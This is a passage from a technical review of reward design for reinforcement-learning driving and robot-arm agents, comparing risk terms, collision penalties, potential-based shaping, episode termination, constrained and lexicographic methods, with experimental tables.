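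| Density | Reward | Collision | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 34.2% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | With risk as well | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 55.6% | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% |
| 0.75 | With risk as well | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% |
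| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 61.9% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 1.0 | With risk as well | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

Adding the risk term cut the collision rate from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent at the lowest density and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent at the highest. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 21 per cent, which matches the average fall in percentage points. Relative to the collision rates without the risk term, the reduction is about 42 per cent.

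None of the agents with the risk term ran out of time, and at the lowest density they drove slightly faster than those without it (3.5 m/s instead of 3.3), so they did not reduce collisions by standing still. However, they left the road much more often. Averaged over the three densities, the extra departures offset about 45 per cent of the reduction in collisions, so the success rate rose by only 12 percentage points.

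Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task, but it may not be necessary. The agents had no incentive to leave the road rather than crash, because leaving the road loses more points than a crash at 4 m/s. A more likely reason is that the risk term penalises closeness to vehicles and obstacles but not to the edge of the road. An agent steering away from a vehicle therefore gets an early warning about the vehicle but almost none about leaving the road.

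The experiment tests the effect of adding reward terms. The level weights and the terminal weight of 50 stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether the weighting formula is good. No agent was trained with a larger collision penalty in place of the risk term, so the study can't show that the penalty had to come before the crash.

### A penalty 50 times larger

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, made that comparison, though with a robot arm and not a car. A simulated arm had to reach a goal on the far side of two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars and had to learn from experience where they stood. It lost 0.05 points per step for time and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, and a collision did not end the episode. In the main version it also lost points within 80 millimetres of a pillar's surface:

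penalty = 1.5 × (1 − clearance/80)²

with the clearance in millimetres. At 40 millimetres, the penalty is 0.375 points per step.

Hao trained the arm with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and then tested it with thicker ones. The agents used for comparison had no distance term in their reward, but their collision penalty was 25 or 50 times larger. The last two columns show how often the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar.

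| Distance term | Collision penalty | Clearance in training layout | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| No | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| No | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Yes | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The larger penalties did not reliably make the arm keep a margin from the pillar. With the thickest pillars, only one of ten training runs succeeded more than half the time at a penalty of 5, and two of ten at a penalty of 10, compared with all 30 runs that used the distance term. Since the collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, multiplying it by 50 does not directly reward the arm for moving further away, while the time penalty favours the shortest path along the surface.

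Raising the penalty to 10 cut collisions with pillars of the original size from 6.5 to 1 per cent. The pillars moved randomly by up to 15 millimetres, so a path along the surface sometimes hit one, which may explain the slightly larger clearance. Traffic is far less predictable than these pillars, so a car trained with a large collision penalty should learn to keep more distance than the arm did. Hao tried only two larger values and does not rule out that an even larger one would work.

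The margin lengthened the arm's path by about 19 per cent, and the arm reached slightly fewer goals. When Hao doubled the weight of the distance term, three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal, so this kind of penalty can stop an agent from learning its task. At the default weight, the term made learning safer. Half of the runs with it had stopped colliding by the first check, after 15,000 steps, while the median run without it took 127,500 steps to stop.

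### Training without a collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the collision penalty. Its reward measures danger with vision-language models, neural networks that relate images to text. One model compares a bird's-eye view of the scene with descriptions of a clear road and of two cars that have collided. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, a larger model describes the danger, and the score falls as the camera image more closely resembles that description.

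The score sets the desired speed. If it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the car earns the most reward by driving at 30 per cent of its top speed. The reward for speed is multiplied by factors for lane position, heading and stability, so if any factor is near zero, the car loses nearly all of the reward. The models run only during training.

Huang and colleagues trained this agent and two others, VLM-RL and ChatScene, in CARLA with and without a collision penalty, three times each, and tested them on ten routes. VLM-RL, their earlier method, uses only the fixed descriptions. ChatScene penalises abrupt acceleration and steering.

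| Reward | Success, with penalty | Without | Collisions per drive, with penalty | Without | Impact speed (km/h), with penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| ChatScene | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their agent, DriveVLM-RL, learned to avoid collisions by recognising danger. It performed well without the penalty, but so did ChatScene, which has no term for danger. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the danger score made up for the missing penalty.

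In these experiments, a crash with another vehicle still ended the drive. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an agent earning 0.5 points per step would lose about 50 points of discounted future reward by crashing, as much as many explicit penalties would deduct.

Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a better test, because agents lost no points for them and the drive continued. DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 of these collisions during training, compared with 556 for ChatScene and 608 for VLM-RL. The three DriveVLM-RL runs varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 176, that the difference could be due to chance. At the end of training, 27 per cent of its drives still included at least one such collision. Recognising danger may have helped these agents, but it was not nearly enough to replace a penalty for hitting people.

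An unreliable danger score can also mislead the agent. When Huang and colleagues ran the larger model on every image, whether or not the detector had found anyone, the success rate fell to 30 per cent. They attribute the drop to false warnings when the road was clear and to delays in computing the reward. This result comes from a single training run.

### Does distance count as an outcome?

Knox and colleagues object to rewards of this kind in principle. They argue that a reward function should measure what people want from a drive, and that keeping away from other vehicles is only a way of getting it. Their examples of reward shaping, which they found in 13 of the 19 publications they examined, include rewards for distance from other vehicles. An agent that pursues such a reward hard enough may drive worse by the standards that matter, and the designer may miss this because the agent learns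 faster at first.

Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a parked van. A risk term that treats both alike favours a path midway between them, although scraping the van would do far less harm than hitting the cyclist. The risk term of Abouelazm and colleagues has this weakness because it depends on an obstacle's size and movement, not on how badly a collision would hurt someone.

The objection is weaker for distance than for some other shaping rewards, such as one for keeping the steering wheel straight. A near miss can frighten people even if nobody is hurt. Abouelazm and colleagues note that some researchers count perceived risk as part of comfort, but they leave it out of their comfort term because the risk term already covers it. Keeping a margin also protects against conditions missing from training, like the thicker pillars in Hao's tests. These are good reasons to reward some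 clearance, but they do not justify a particular curve or weight. The 2025 study does not establish that following at half the safe distance for one step is as bad as losing 0.4 points of progress.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and adding only shaping rewards with a known guarantee. The best-known guarantee comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

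F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the agent moves from s to the next situation s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Any other kind of added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, illustrates the problem with a simulated bicycle that loses one point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds three points for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it, the agent can step forward and back for ever, gaining one point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm reported such behaviour in 1998 in a bicycle agent that rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. If the three points come from a rise in potential instead, a step back loses them, so the agent gains nothing by circling.

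Over a whole drive of n steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

total addition = γⁿ·Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Every policy begins with the same potential, so if the potential at the end is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot alter which policy is best.

The risk terms in these driving and robot studies do not meet this condition. They subtract points for the danger at each step, whereas a potential-based term would depend on changes in danger. Suppose a car follows another too closely for 20 steps at a danger level of 0.8. A direct penalty deducts 16 points before discounting. If the potential is set to minus the danger, the agent loses about 0.8 points as it closes in and gains 0.8 when it drops back, so the discounted total is exactly zero.

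The guarantee would therefore remove the effect that Hao wanted. A potential-based term could speed up learning by warning the agent early, but it would leave the best policy the same as under the collision penalty alone, which for the robot arm means passing close to the pillar. Hao says that the distance term changes the best policy by design. Potential-based shaping would also preserve the fault in cars whose collision penalty is far too small for human-level safety. DriveVLM-RL does not fit the scheme either, because its danger score is part of the main reward and there is no separate true reward to preserve.

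If the true reward is already right, designers can get the same help without adding any reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates whether the potential is used to shape its rewards or added to its initial value estimates. A designer could start training with low estimates for dangerous situations and let experience correct them. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each situation and action, so it does not apply exactly to the neural networks in driving agents.

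The condition on the end of the drive is easy to overlook. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes setting the potential to zero in every terminal state as the standard way to keep the guarantee. If the danger is 1 just before a crash, the potential then rises from −1 to 0 at impact, and the agent gains a point. This gain only offsets what the agent lost as the danger rose, and the collision penalty still applies in full. If the designer leaves the potential at −1 instead, the agent loses up to one point more for a crash than it would under the true reward, and the best policy may change. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately accepts such a change in exchange for faster learning.

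## Ending the drive or scaling down the reward

When a crash ends the drive, the car loses all the reward it could still have earned, and this loss can deter crashes without a large collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward for CaRL, their driving agent, around this effect. The car earns reward only for progress along its route. Serious violations end the drive, while lesser ones scale down the reward for progress instead of subtracting from it.

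Ending an episode when the agent violates a constraint is an older idea. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) recommends it for constraints in general, on the grounds that an ideal policy never breaks them and so doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. Sisask and colleagues add that a real drive also ends after a collision.

### Progress multiplied by factors

CaRL's reward at each step is

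reward = share of the route covered × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The share is a percentage, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p equals 1 while the car obeys a rule and drops towards 0 when the car breaks it.

| Violation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre (outside junctions) | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
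| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being within a second of a collision at present speed | 0.5 |
| Exceeding any of six comfort limits | Falls by 1/12 for each limit, to 0.5 at worst |

Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and failing to move for 90 seconds. The final penalty, T, is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other four events.

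On a one-kilometre route where each metre is worth 0.1 points and the speed limit is 30 km/h, a car driving at the limit covers 0.83 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 0.083 points. At 34 km/h it covers 0.94 metres, but the speeding factor is 0.5, so it earns only 0.047 points. The car can't make up the difference later, because it earns points for each stretch of road only once.

Suppose the car is halfway along the route, driving at the limit, when it hits another vehicle. The reward for that step is 0.083 − 1, or about −0.92. The drive also ends, so the car doesn't earn the 50 points for the second half. Ignoring discounting, the crash lowers its total reward by about 51 points, one of which comes from the explicit penalty.

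A car that brakes violently to a halt makes no progress in the next step, so it has no reward for the comfort factor to reduce. CaRL therefore keeps applying the comfort and near-miss factors for 500 steps after a violation. At 30 km/h the car covers about 417 metres in that time, so it can lose 21 points for a single near miss.

### Why the final penalty is only 1 point

Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the agent does not lose points for starting to drive. A beginner that never moves scores 0. With T at 1, a beginner that drives 10 metres and then crashes earns 1 point and loses 1, so driving any further scores better than staying still. With T at 50, it would have to cover 500 metres before its first crash to break even, which few beginners manage.

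The factors need similar care because an untrained agent jerks the wheel and pedals, breaking the comfort limits almost constantly. If that set the reward to zero, driving would earn no more than standing still, and the agent would get no signal that it was moving in the right direction. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a factor to stay above zero if an untrained agent can't avoid triggering it. The car still earns a quarter of the normal reward when CaRL's comfort and near-miss factors are both at their lowest. Factors such as the one for oncoming lanes can fall to zero because even an untrained agent spends some time in the correct lane.

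Subtracting penalties for poor driving style can give the car a reason to stop or end the drive early, but multiplying does not, because the product is never negative.

Termination also becomes a stronger deterrent as the agent improves. A beginner that would have earned only 2 more points loses 3 by crashing, while an expert halfway along its route loses 51. Knox and colleagues wanted the same effect from a penalty that rises during training, but termination produces it without a set schedule.

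CaRL's reward gives the agent a reason to drive carefully, but almost no reason to stay parked if it drives badly. A crash can take away at most one trip's reward plus a point, whereas matching the human crash rate would require losing the reward from about 80,000 trips. A drive that ends in a crash halfway returns 49 points and a parked car returns 0, so this reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to older ones. Even if every failed drive crashed immediately, driving would score as well as parking with one success per 100 crashes.

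### The comparison with Roach

The reward that CaRL replaced came from Roach, a 2021 agent that many later planners copied. At every step, hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and orientation, and Roach adds up rewards for matching them. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with each reward and varied the mini-batch size, the number of time steps used for each update. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of CARLA driving scores over five training runs.

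| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The Roach reward's detailed guidance helped at the smaller size, but at the larger size, agents trained with it had begun to accelerate by the end of training and had not learned to steer. The drop from 34 to 2 is a much firmer finding than CaRL's lead over Roach, because their best results differ by only four points, well within the variation between runs.

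The collapsed agents had got stuck standing still on many routes. A stationary car that is centred in its lane and pointing along it gets the full rewards for position and orientation, and loses only on speed. If it accelerates before it can steer, it gains a little on speed but drifts out of its lane and loses the other two rewards. Any small change from standing still therefore lowers its total reward, even though a competent driver would get more. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make it harder for the agent to stop behaving this way, because they average out random variation that might otherwise lead it to do something different.

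The Roach reward's other failure was that agents waited at green lights, as described earlier. One agent still did this after about two million training steps. A fully trained one slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Under the Roach reward, a car can collect the reward for standing at a red light every time the light turns red. In CaRL, the whole route is worth 100 points, and a car earns none of them while stationary.

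Tolerating large mini-batches matters because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. When Jaeger and colleagues raised the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch to 16,384, CaRL's driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was below 38 because they had meanwhile given the agent a wider but coarser view of its surroundings. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 73, but it is told in advance which dangerous situation the simulator will stage. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but the 42-point gap between it and CaRL is weak evidence about the rewards because Roach trained on a thirtieth of the data.

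*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to a car that sees only through a camera. The work started with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and text into driving actions. The model had first learned by imitating an expert, and reinforcement learning then trained it to correct its planned path and speed.

| Training steps | Mini-batch | Driving score |
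|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 18.4 |
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

With the smallest mini-batch, the extra training made the car worse than the model it started from. The amount of data increased along with the mini-batch size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the results fit the earlier finding that this reward needs large-scale training.

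### Is it the multiplication that helps?

The Roach comparison replaced the whole reward, so it does not isolate the effect of multiplication. A version of CaRL for the nuPlan benchmark comes closer to doing so. Jaeger and colleagues added the terms for time to collision, speed limits and comfort to the progress reward instead of multiplying by them, using the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. The nuPlan score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in reactive traffic. This version also had twice as much training data, so the switch to addition may explain only part of the improvement.

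In preliminary experiments in CARLA, adding the same terms made the agent worse. With nuPlan's weights, a parked car can earn up to 11 of 16 points by satisfying every term except progress. The car settles into standing still in CARLA, where it starts from rest, but not in nuPlan, because there it starts each scene at the recorded human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the sum only for getting the highest possible nuPlan score.

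*How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), an earlier study outside driving, also found mixed results when it compared multiplied and summed rewards on standard learning tasks. On one task, PPO agents trained on the product scored 1,435 points when graded by the summed reward, while agents trained on the sum scored 1,875. The scores of the agents trained on the product varied less, with a standard deviation of 220 instead of 374. The study concludes that products are not strictly better but give more consistent results.

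### Little to lose near the destination

How strongly termination deters a crash depends on how much reward the agent could still earn. On the one-kilometre route, an agent that crashes halfway loses 51 points before discounting. It loses 3 points with 20 metres to go and 1.2 with 2 metres to go, although the crash may be just as bad for anyone the car hits.

Whether this makes the car reckless depends on what it gains by taking a risk. Suppose it can pull out at once, with some chance of a crash, or wait five seconds for a safe gap. CaRL has no penalty for time, so without discounting waiting loses nothing and no risk is worth taking. But training used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward five seconds later worth only 60.5 per cent as much. If R is the discounted value of the remaining route, pulling out has the higher expected return when

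crash risk < 0.395 × R / (R + T)

The table applies this to a car that drives at 30 km/h once it gets going, leaving out the factor for near misses.

| Distance left | Value of the rest (R) | Loss from a crash | Highest risk worth taking | The same with T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 8.3 | 9.3 | 35% | 39% |
| 20 m | 1.8 | 2.8 | 25% | 39% |
| 2 m | 0.2 | 1.2 | 7% | 39% |

Near the destination, the car has less to lose by crashing but also less to gain by hurrying. These effects cancel without the final penalty, so adding it should make the car more careful towards the end. The first row is more worrying, because discounting shrinks the 50 points for the second half of the route to 8.3 and makes a one-in-three crash risk acceptable to save five seconds. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a complete route without violations is best under both the reward and the driving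 score. This leaves open how much risk the agent should take when it can't be sure of such a drive.

Having little to lose in a crash becomes a problem when what the agent can gain does not also shrink, as in nuPlan. Its scenes always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once the car finishes, it can earn no more progress, so a crash reduces its reward by at most the final penalty. Agents trained this way drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions.

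Jaeger and colleagues reduced this problem with a survival bonus. They multiplied the ordinary reward by 0.4 and added 0.4 points for every step without a terminal event, or 60 points over the 150 steps of a scene. A car that finishes its route after 12 seconds and then crashes loses 12 points. The problem remains near the end of the scene, where a crash with half a second left would lose the car only 2 points.

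Qiu and colleagues deliberately give a smaller penalty for some failures to reach the goal when they happen close to it. A vehicle that narrowly misses its exit has done better than one that drove the wrong way from the start, but the same reasoning does not apply to hitting someone.

### A scrape, a stop sign and a fatal crash

Like a fixed collision penalty, termination by itself ignores severity. CaRL receives the same final penalty for touching a parked car at walking pace as for running over a pedestrian. Termination also barely distinguishes between types of violation, since halfway along the route CaRL loses 50 points for ignoring a stop sign and 51 for killing someone. The one-point difference does help when the car faces a permanent obstacle, because ramming it returns −1 while waiting out the 90 seconds returns 0.

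One remedy is to put a larger explicit penalty back. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) deducts 500 points for a collision and ends the drive as well, against a bonus of 200 for arriving, so a crash on the last metre remains expensive. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, make the penalty depend on speed. Their planner simulates several candidate paths for two seconds each. A path earns up to 8 points per step for progress, multiplied by a factor that falls as the car strays from its route, lane centre or heading. The first collision on a path loses

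40 × (1 + 0.5 × speed / 5), with the speed in m/s

up to a maximum of 60 points, which the penalty reaches at 5 m/s. A scrape at 1 m/s thus loses 44 points and any crash above 18 km/h loses 60. This separates a scrape from a hard impact but not a crash at 20 km/h from one at 80, and 60 points is no more than the car can earn in seven and a half steps of full progress. The real drive in the simulator ends at any collision.

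Rowe and colleagues stop the offending vehicle where it is instead of ending its episode. The vehicle still loses its chance of further progress, but it stays in the scene as an obstacle for the others.

### A product with extra penalties

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, combine factors and subtracted penalties for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded drives without a simulator. They grade stretches of 3.2 seconds, or 32 steps. The reward for each step is

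progress × area × centre × direction × speed × time to collision × comfort − area penalty − time-to-collision penalty

The comfort factor never drops below 0.5, and the others never drop below 0.1. Breaking one rule badly therefore still leaves at least a tenth of the reward for progress, though breaking two can leave only a hundredth. The subtracted penalties apply when the car is well over the edge of the drivable area or when the time to collision drops below 0.95 seconds. They can penalize a car that has stopped in a dangerous place, which the factors cannot do because a stopped car earns no reward for progress for them to reduce.

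If the car hits something or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch returns −5. A recorded drive can't end early, so training imitates termination by setting the value of everything after the stretch to zero. Unlike CaRL's agent, this one also loses the progress it made just before the crash. If a step at the speed limit earns 1 point, a perfect stretch returns about 27.5 after discounting, so lost progress is again most of the deterrent.

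Selim and colleagues did not try a different reward, and their experiments give little evidence about the one they used. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, an agent that only imitated human drivers scored 89.8 in non-reactive traffic and 82.4 in reactive traffic. Training the same network with the reward changed the scores to 89.4 and 83.4, which is within the variation between checkpoints. The scores rose to 91.3 and 84.3 when the training also penalised manoeuvres that did not fit the recorded behaviour of the surrounding traffic.

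### Training on a benchmark's score

Several other planners from 2026 are trained with a product that was already used as a test score. The NAVSIM benchmark grades a planned path of a few seconds with the PDM score, a number between 0 and 1. Like nuPlan's score, it multiplies a weighted average by factors that fall to zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the road. Its average covers progress, time to collision and comfort. *DynVLA* (2026) and *RAF-VLA* (2026) use the PDM score as the reward for a whole path. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a variant with further penalties for speeding and for driving too close to the car in front. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the score and rewards the planner with the predictions. This raised the planner's driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, from 40.2 to 51.4.

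Under such a score, a crash reduces the reward for that path to zero however much of the route remains, so the car loses as much by crashing near its destination as anywhere else. The score still doesn't reflect how severe a crash is, and the usual training method makes this worse. It samples several paths for the same scene and favours those that score above the group's average. If every path ends in a collision, they all score zero, and the planner doesn't learn to prefer a path that hits the obstacle at 10 km/h over one that hits it at 50.

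The weights inside the average also matter. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) lists the weights for one planner, Qwen-Drive, as 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. With these weights, a path that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless would get half the maximum. nuPlan's score prevents this by falling to zero when the car makes too little progress, but the same paper describes a training reward that omits that rule.

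*CARE-Drive* (2026) strengthens the incentive to move by adding a progress bonus in the second stage of training. A path receives the bonus only if it passes all four checks, for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. The bonus is e × (2 − e), where e is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, so a path with half the possible progress gains 0.75 points. Because the comfort check is also required, no path earns the bonus when only hard braking can avoid a crash, and the ordinary score has to separate the safe paths from the others.

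## Constraints and strict priority in place of weights

A collision penalty determines how much other reward would offset a crash, and so does the reward that a car loses when a crash ends its drive. The designer can instead limit how often the car may crash and let training find that amount. Another alternative is strict priority, under which no amount of other reward can offset a crash.

### A limit on crashes

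In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives two numbers at every step, a reward for goals such as progress and comfort, and a cost for danger. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. If a crash ends the drive, the expected cost of a drive is then the probability of a crash, ignoring discounting. The task is to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

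With d at 1/80,000, the car may crash once in 80,000 drives on average, which matches the human rate for 10 km trips.

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common approach to this problem is the Lagrangian one. It turns the limit into part of the quantity that training pushes upward:

L = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to increase L, and it changes the multiplier λ according to how the measured cost compares with the limit:

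λ ← λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

where η is a step size. Suppose d is 0.01, η is 1,000 and the agent crashes in 3 per cent of its drives. The multiplier then rises by 20. If the crash rate later drops to 0.4 per cent, the multiplier falls by 6.

While λ stays fixed, λ × d is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises its reward minus λ points per crash. λ is therefore an ordinary collision weight that training finds. The designer chooses the acceptable risk, d, and λ depends on how much reward the agent has to give up to stay within it. If the designer doubled all the progress rewards, λ would double and the best policy would stay the same.

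An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two policies and a cost limit of 8. The first policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first, but only the second stays within the limit. With a multiplier λ on cost, their scores are 90 − 12λ and 70 − 5λ, which are equal when λ is about 2.86. Below that value the agent chooses the first policy and exceeds the limit, so λ rises; above it, the agent chooses the second and λ falls.

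If these are the only two policies, the agent can do better by mixing them. Using the first in three of every seven drives brings the average reward to 78.6 and the average cost to exactly 8, which satisfies the constraint even though those three drives follow a policy that breaks it. Similarly, a car could take a large risk at one junction if the rest of its driving were safe enough. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a remedy called Feasible Actor Critic, which learns a separate multiplier for each situation, so that safe driving on a quiet road cannot offset the risk at a dangerous junction.

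Very low limits cause further trouble. Suppose the limit is one crash in 80,000 drives and a car crashes twice that often. A batch of 10,000 drives then has a 78 per cent chance of containing no crash, and the multiplier falls after each crash-free batch. It still rises on average, but in rare jumps. The multiplier also rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent breaks the constraint during training even if it satisfies it at the end.

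A limit of zero doesn't produce an agent that never crashes either. The cost is never negative, so under the update above the multiplier can rise but not fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for zero collisions between simulated agents and caps the multiplier. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the agent is again trained with a fixed collision penalty that the designer chose.

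Designers can set several limits, each with its own multiplier. *CRLLK* (2025) does this for lane keeping and collisions and tests the result in simulation and in the real world. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) limits two signs of an impending skid, the car's rate of turn and the angle at which it slides sideways.

Several limits can be impossible to meet together. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a car with a maximum acceleration, which also limits braking, and a minimum distance from pedestrians. If someone steps into the road late, the car cannot meet both limits. When a simulated car learned from expert driving with only the acceleration limit, it hit more pedestrians than the expert did because it could not brake hard enough. Multipliers don't resolve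 this conflict, because at least one limit stays violated, so its multiplier keeps rising and the balance comes to depend partly on the step sizes. The designer still has to decide which limit to relax.

### An experiment with a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin avoid the problem of rare crashes by limiting estimated risk. For each planned path, they multiply the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Their cost function gives equal weight to three quantities: the average risk to everyone involved, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer.

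Li and Okhrin trained agents in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, and tested them on 75 other scenes. Since the cost was close to zero most of the time, they used prioritised replay, which repeats an experience more often if the agent's networks predicted its reward or cost badly. The agents also had a memory of recent observations. For comparison, they trained one agent without the risk cost and another that subtracted it from the reward as a fixed penalty. The table shows the average risk to other road users.

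| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Risk cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Constraint, no memory | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Constraint, no prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Constraint with both | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

The first two agents have no limit, so their results are the same in every column. The full agent imposed less risk as the limit tightened, and at the strictest limit it imposed less than half as much as the penalty agent. Without prioritised replay, the constrained agent did about as well as the penalty agent, and a stricter limit did not help. The experiment therefore supports combining a constraint with prioritised replay, but not the constraint alone. The experiment included only one penalty agent for this cost, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap. The results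 varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages for both the full agent and the penalty agent.

Li and Okhrin also trained agents whose cost counted only the risk to their own car. At limits of 0.6 and 0.75, these agents had a higher risk to themselves than the full agent, whose cost counted the risk to everyone (0.041 compared with 0.029 at the strictest limit). At a limit of 1.0, their risk was lower (0.025 compared with 0.031).

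The reward in this experiment still contained hand-set collision penalties, so the limit did not replace every weight. The limit is also hard to interpret because it applies to a discounted sum of three different quantities. A regulator could debate whether one crash per 80,000 trips is acceptable, but would have little basis for choosing between limits of 0.6 and 0.75.

### Optimising the goals in order

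To set a constraint, the designer must know what level of safety is attainable. If the limit is too strict, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose, the agent can meet it while being less safe than it could be. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that need no such limit. The agent first maximizes the return for the top goal, then improves the second goal among policies that are nearly as good on the first, and so on down the ranking.

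One family of their algorithms learns a separate value estimate for each goal. Suppose a car behind a stopped van has three options.

| Action | Estimated crash risk | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10% | 10 |
| Edge out to see | 0.12% | 14 |
| Overtake now | 0.40% | 20 |

With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, the agent keeps every action with a risk of at most 0.15 per cent. This rules out overtaking, and the agent edges out because that brings more progress than waiting. With a tolerance of 0.01 points, it would wait. In one version, the update for each lower-priority goal also includes only permitted actions at later steps, so the progress estimate excludes gains from a risky manoeuvre further on.

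The second family adjusts the policy directly and works with algorithms such as PPO. Once the agent stops improving on the first goal, its result becomes the limit for the next stage:

maximise the second goal, subject to first goal ≥ best result so far − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. A multiplier enforces this limit just as in constrained learning, but the limit comes from the agent's own performance. In practice the stages run together, with slower learning rates for lower goals, so that each goal settles before the next one has much influence.

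Skalse and colleagues proved that the value-based algorithms converge to a lexicographically best policy. The proof requires a finite number of situations and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. They call this condition quite strong, because nobody generally knows that difference in advance. The condition presumably applies only to actions whose values differ, because read literally it would rule out exact ties, and strict priority lets the second goal matter only when there is a tie.

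For larger tolerances they proved a weaker guarantee, that in the long run the agent's return on the top goal falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the tolerance, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every decision. The policy-based algorithms keep whatever guarantee the underlying algorithm has for a single goal.

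The experiments compared three of these algorithms with three constrained methods in simple simulations, with ten runs of each. In a pole-balancing task with an unsafe zone, most of the methods became fairly safe. Of these, the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward, while the two policy-based ones gave up more reward for safety. In a grid with forbidden squares, where random pushes moved the agent in 10 per cent of steps, the value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based agents were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward.

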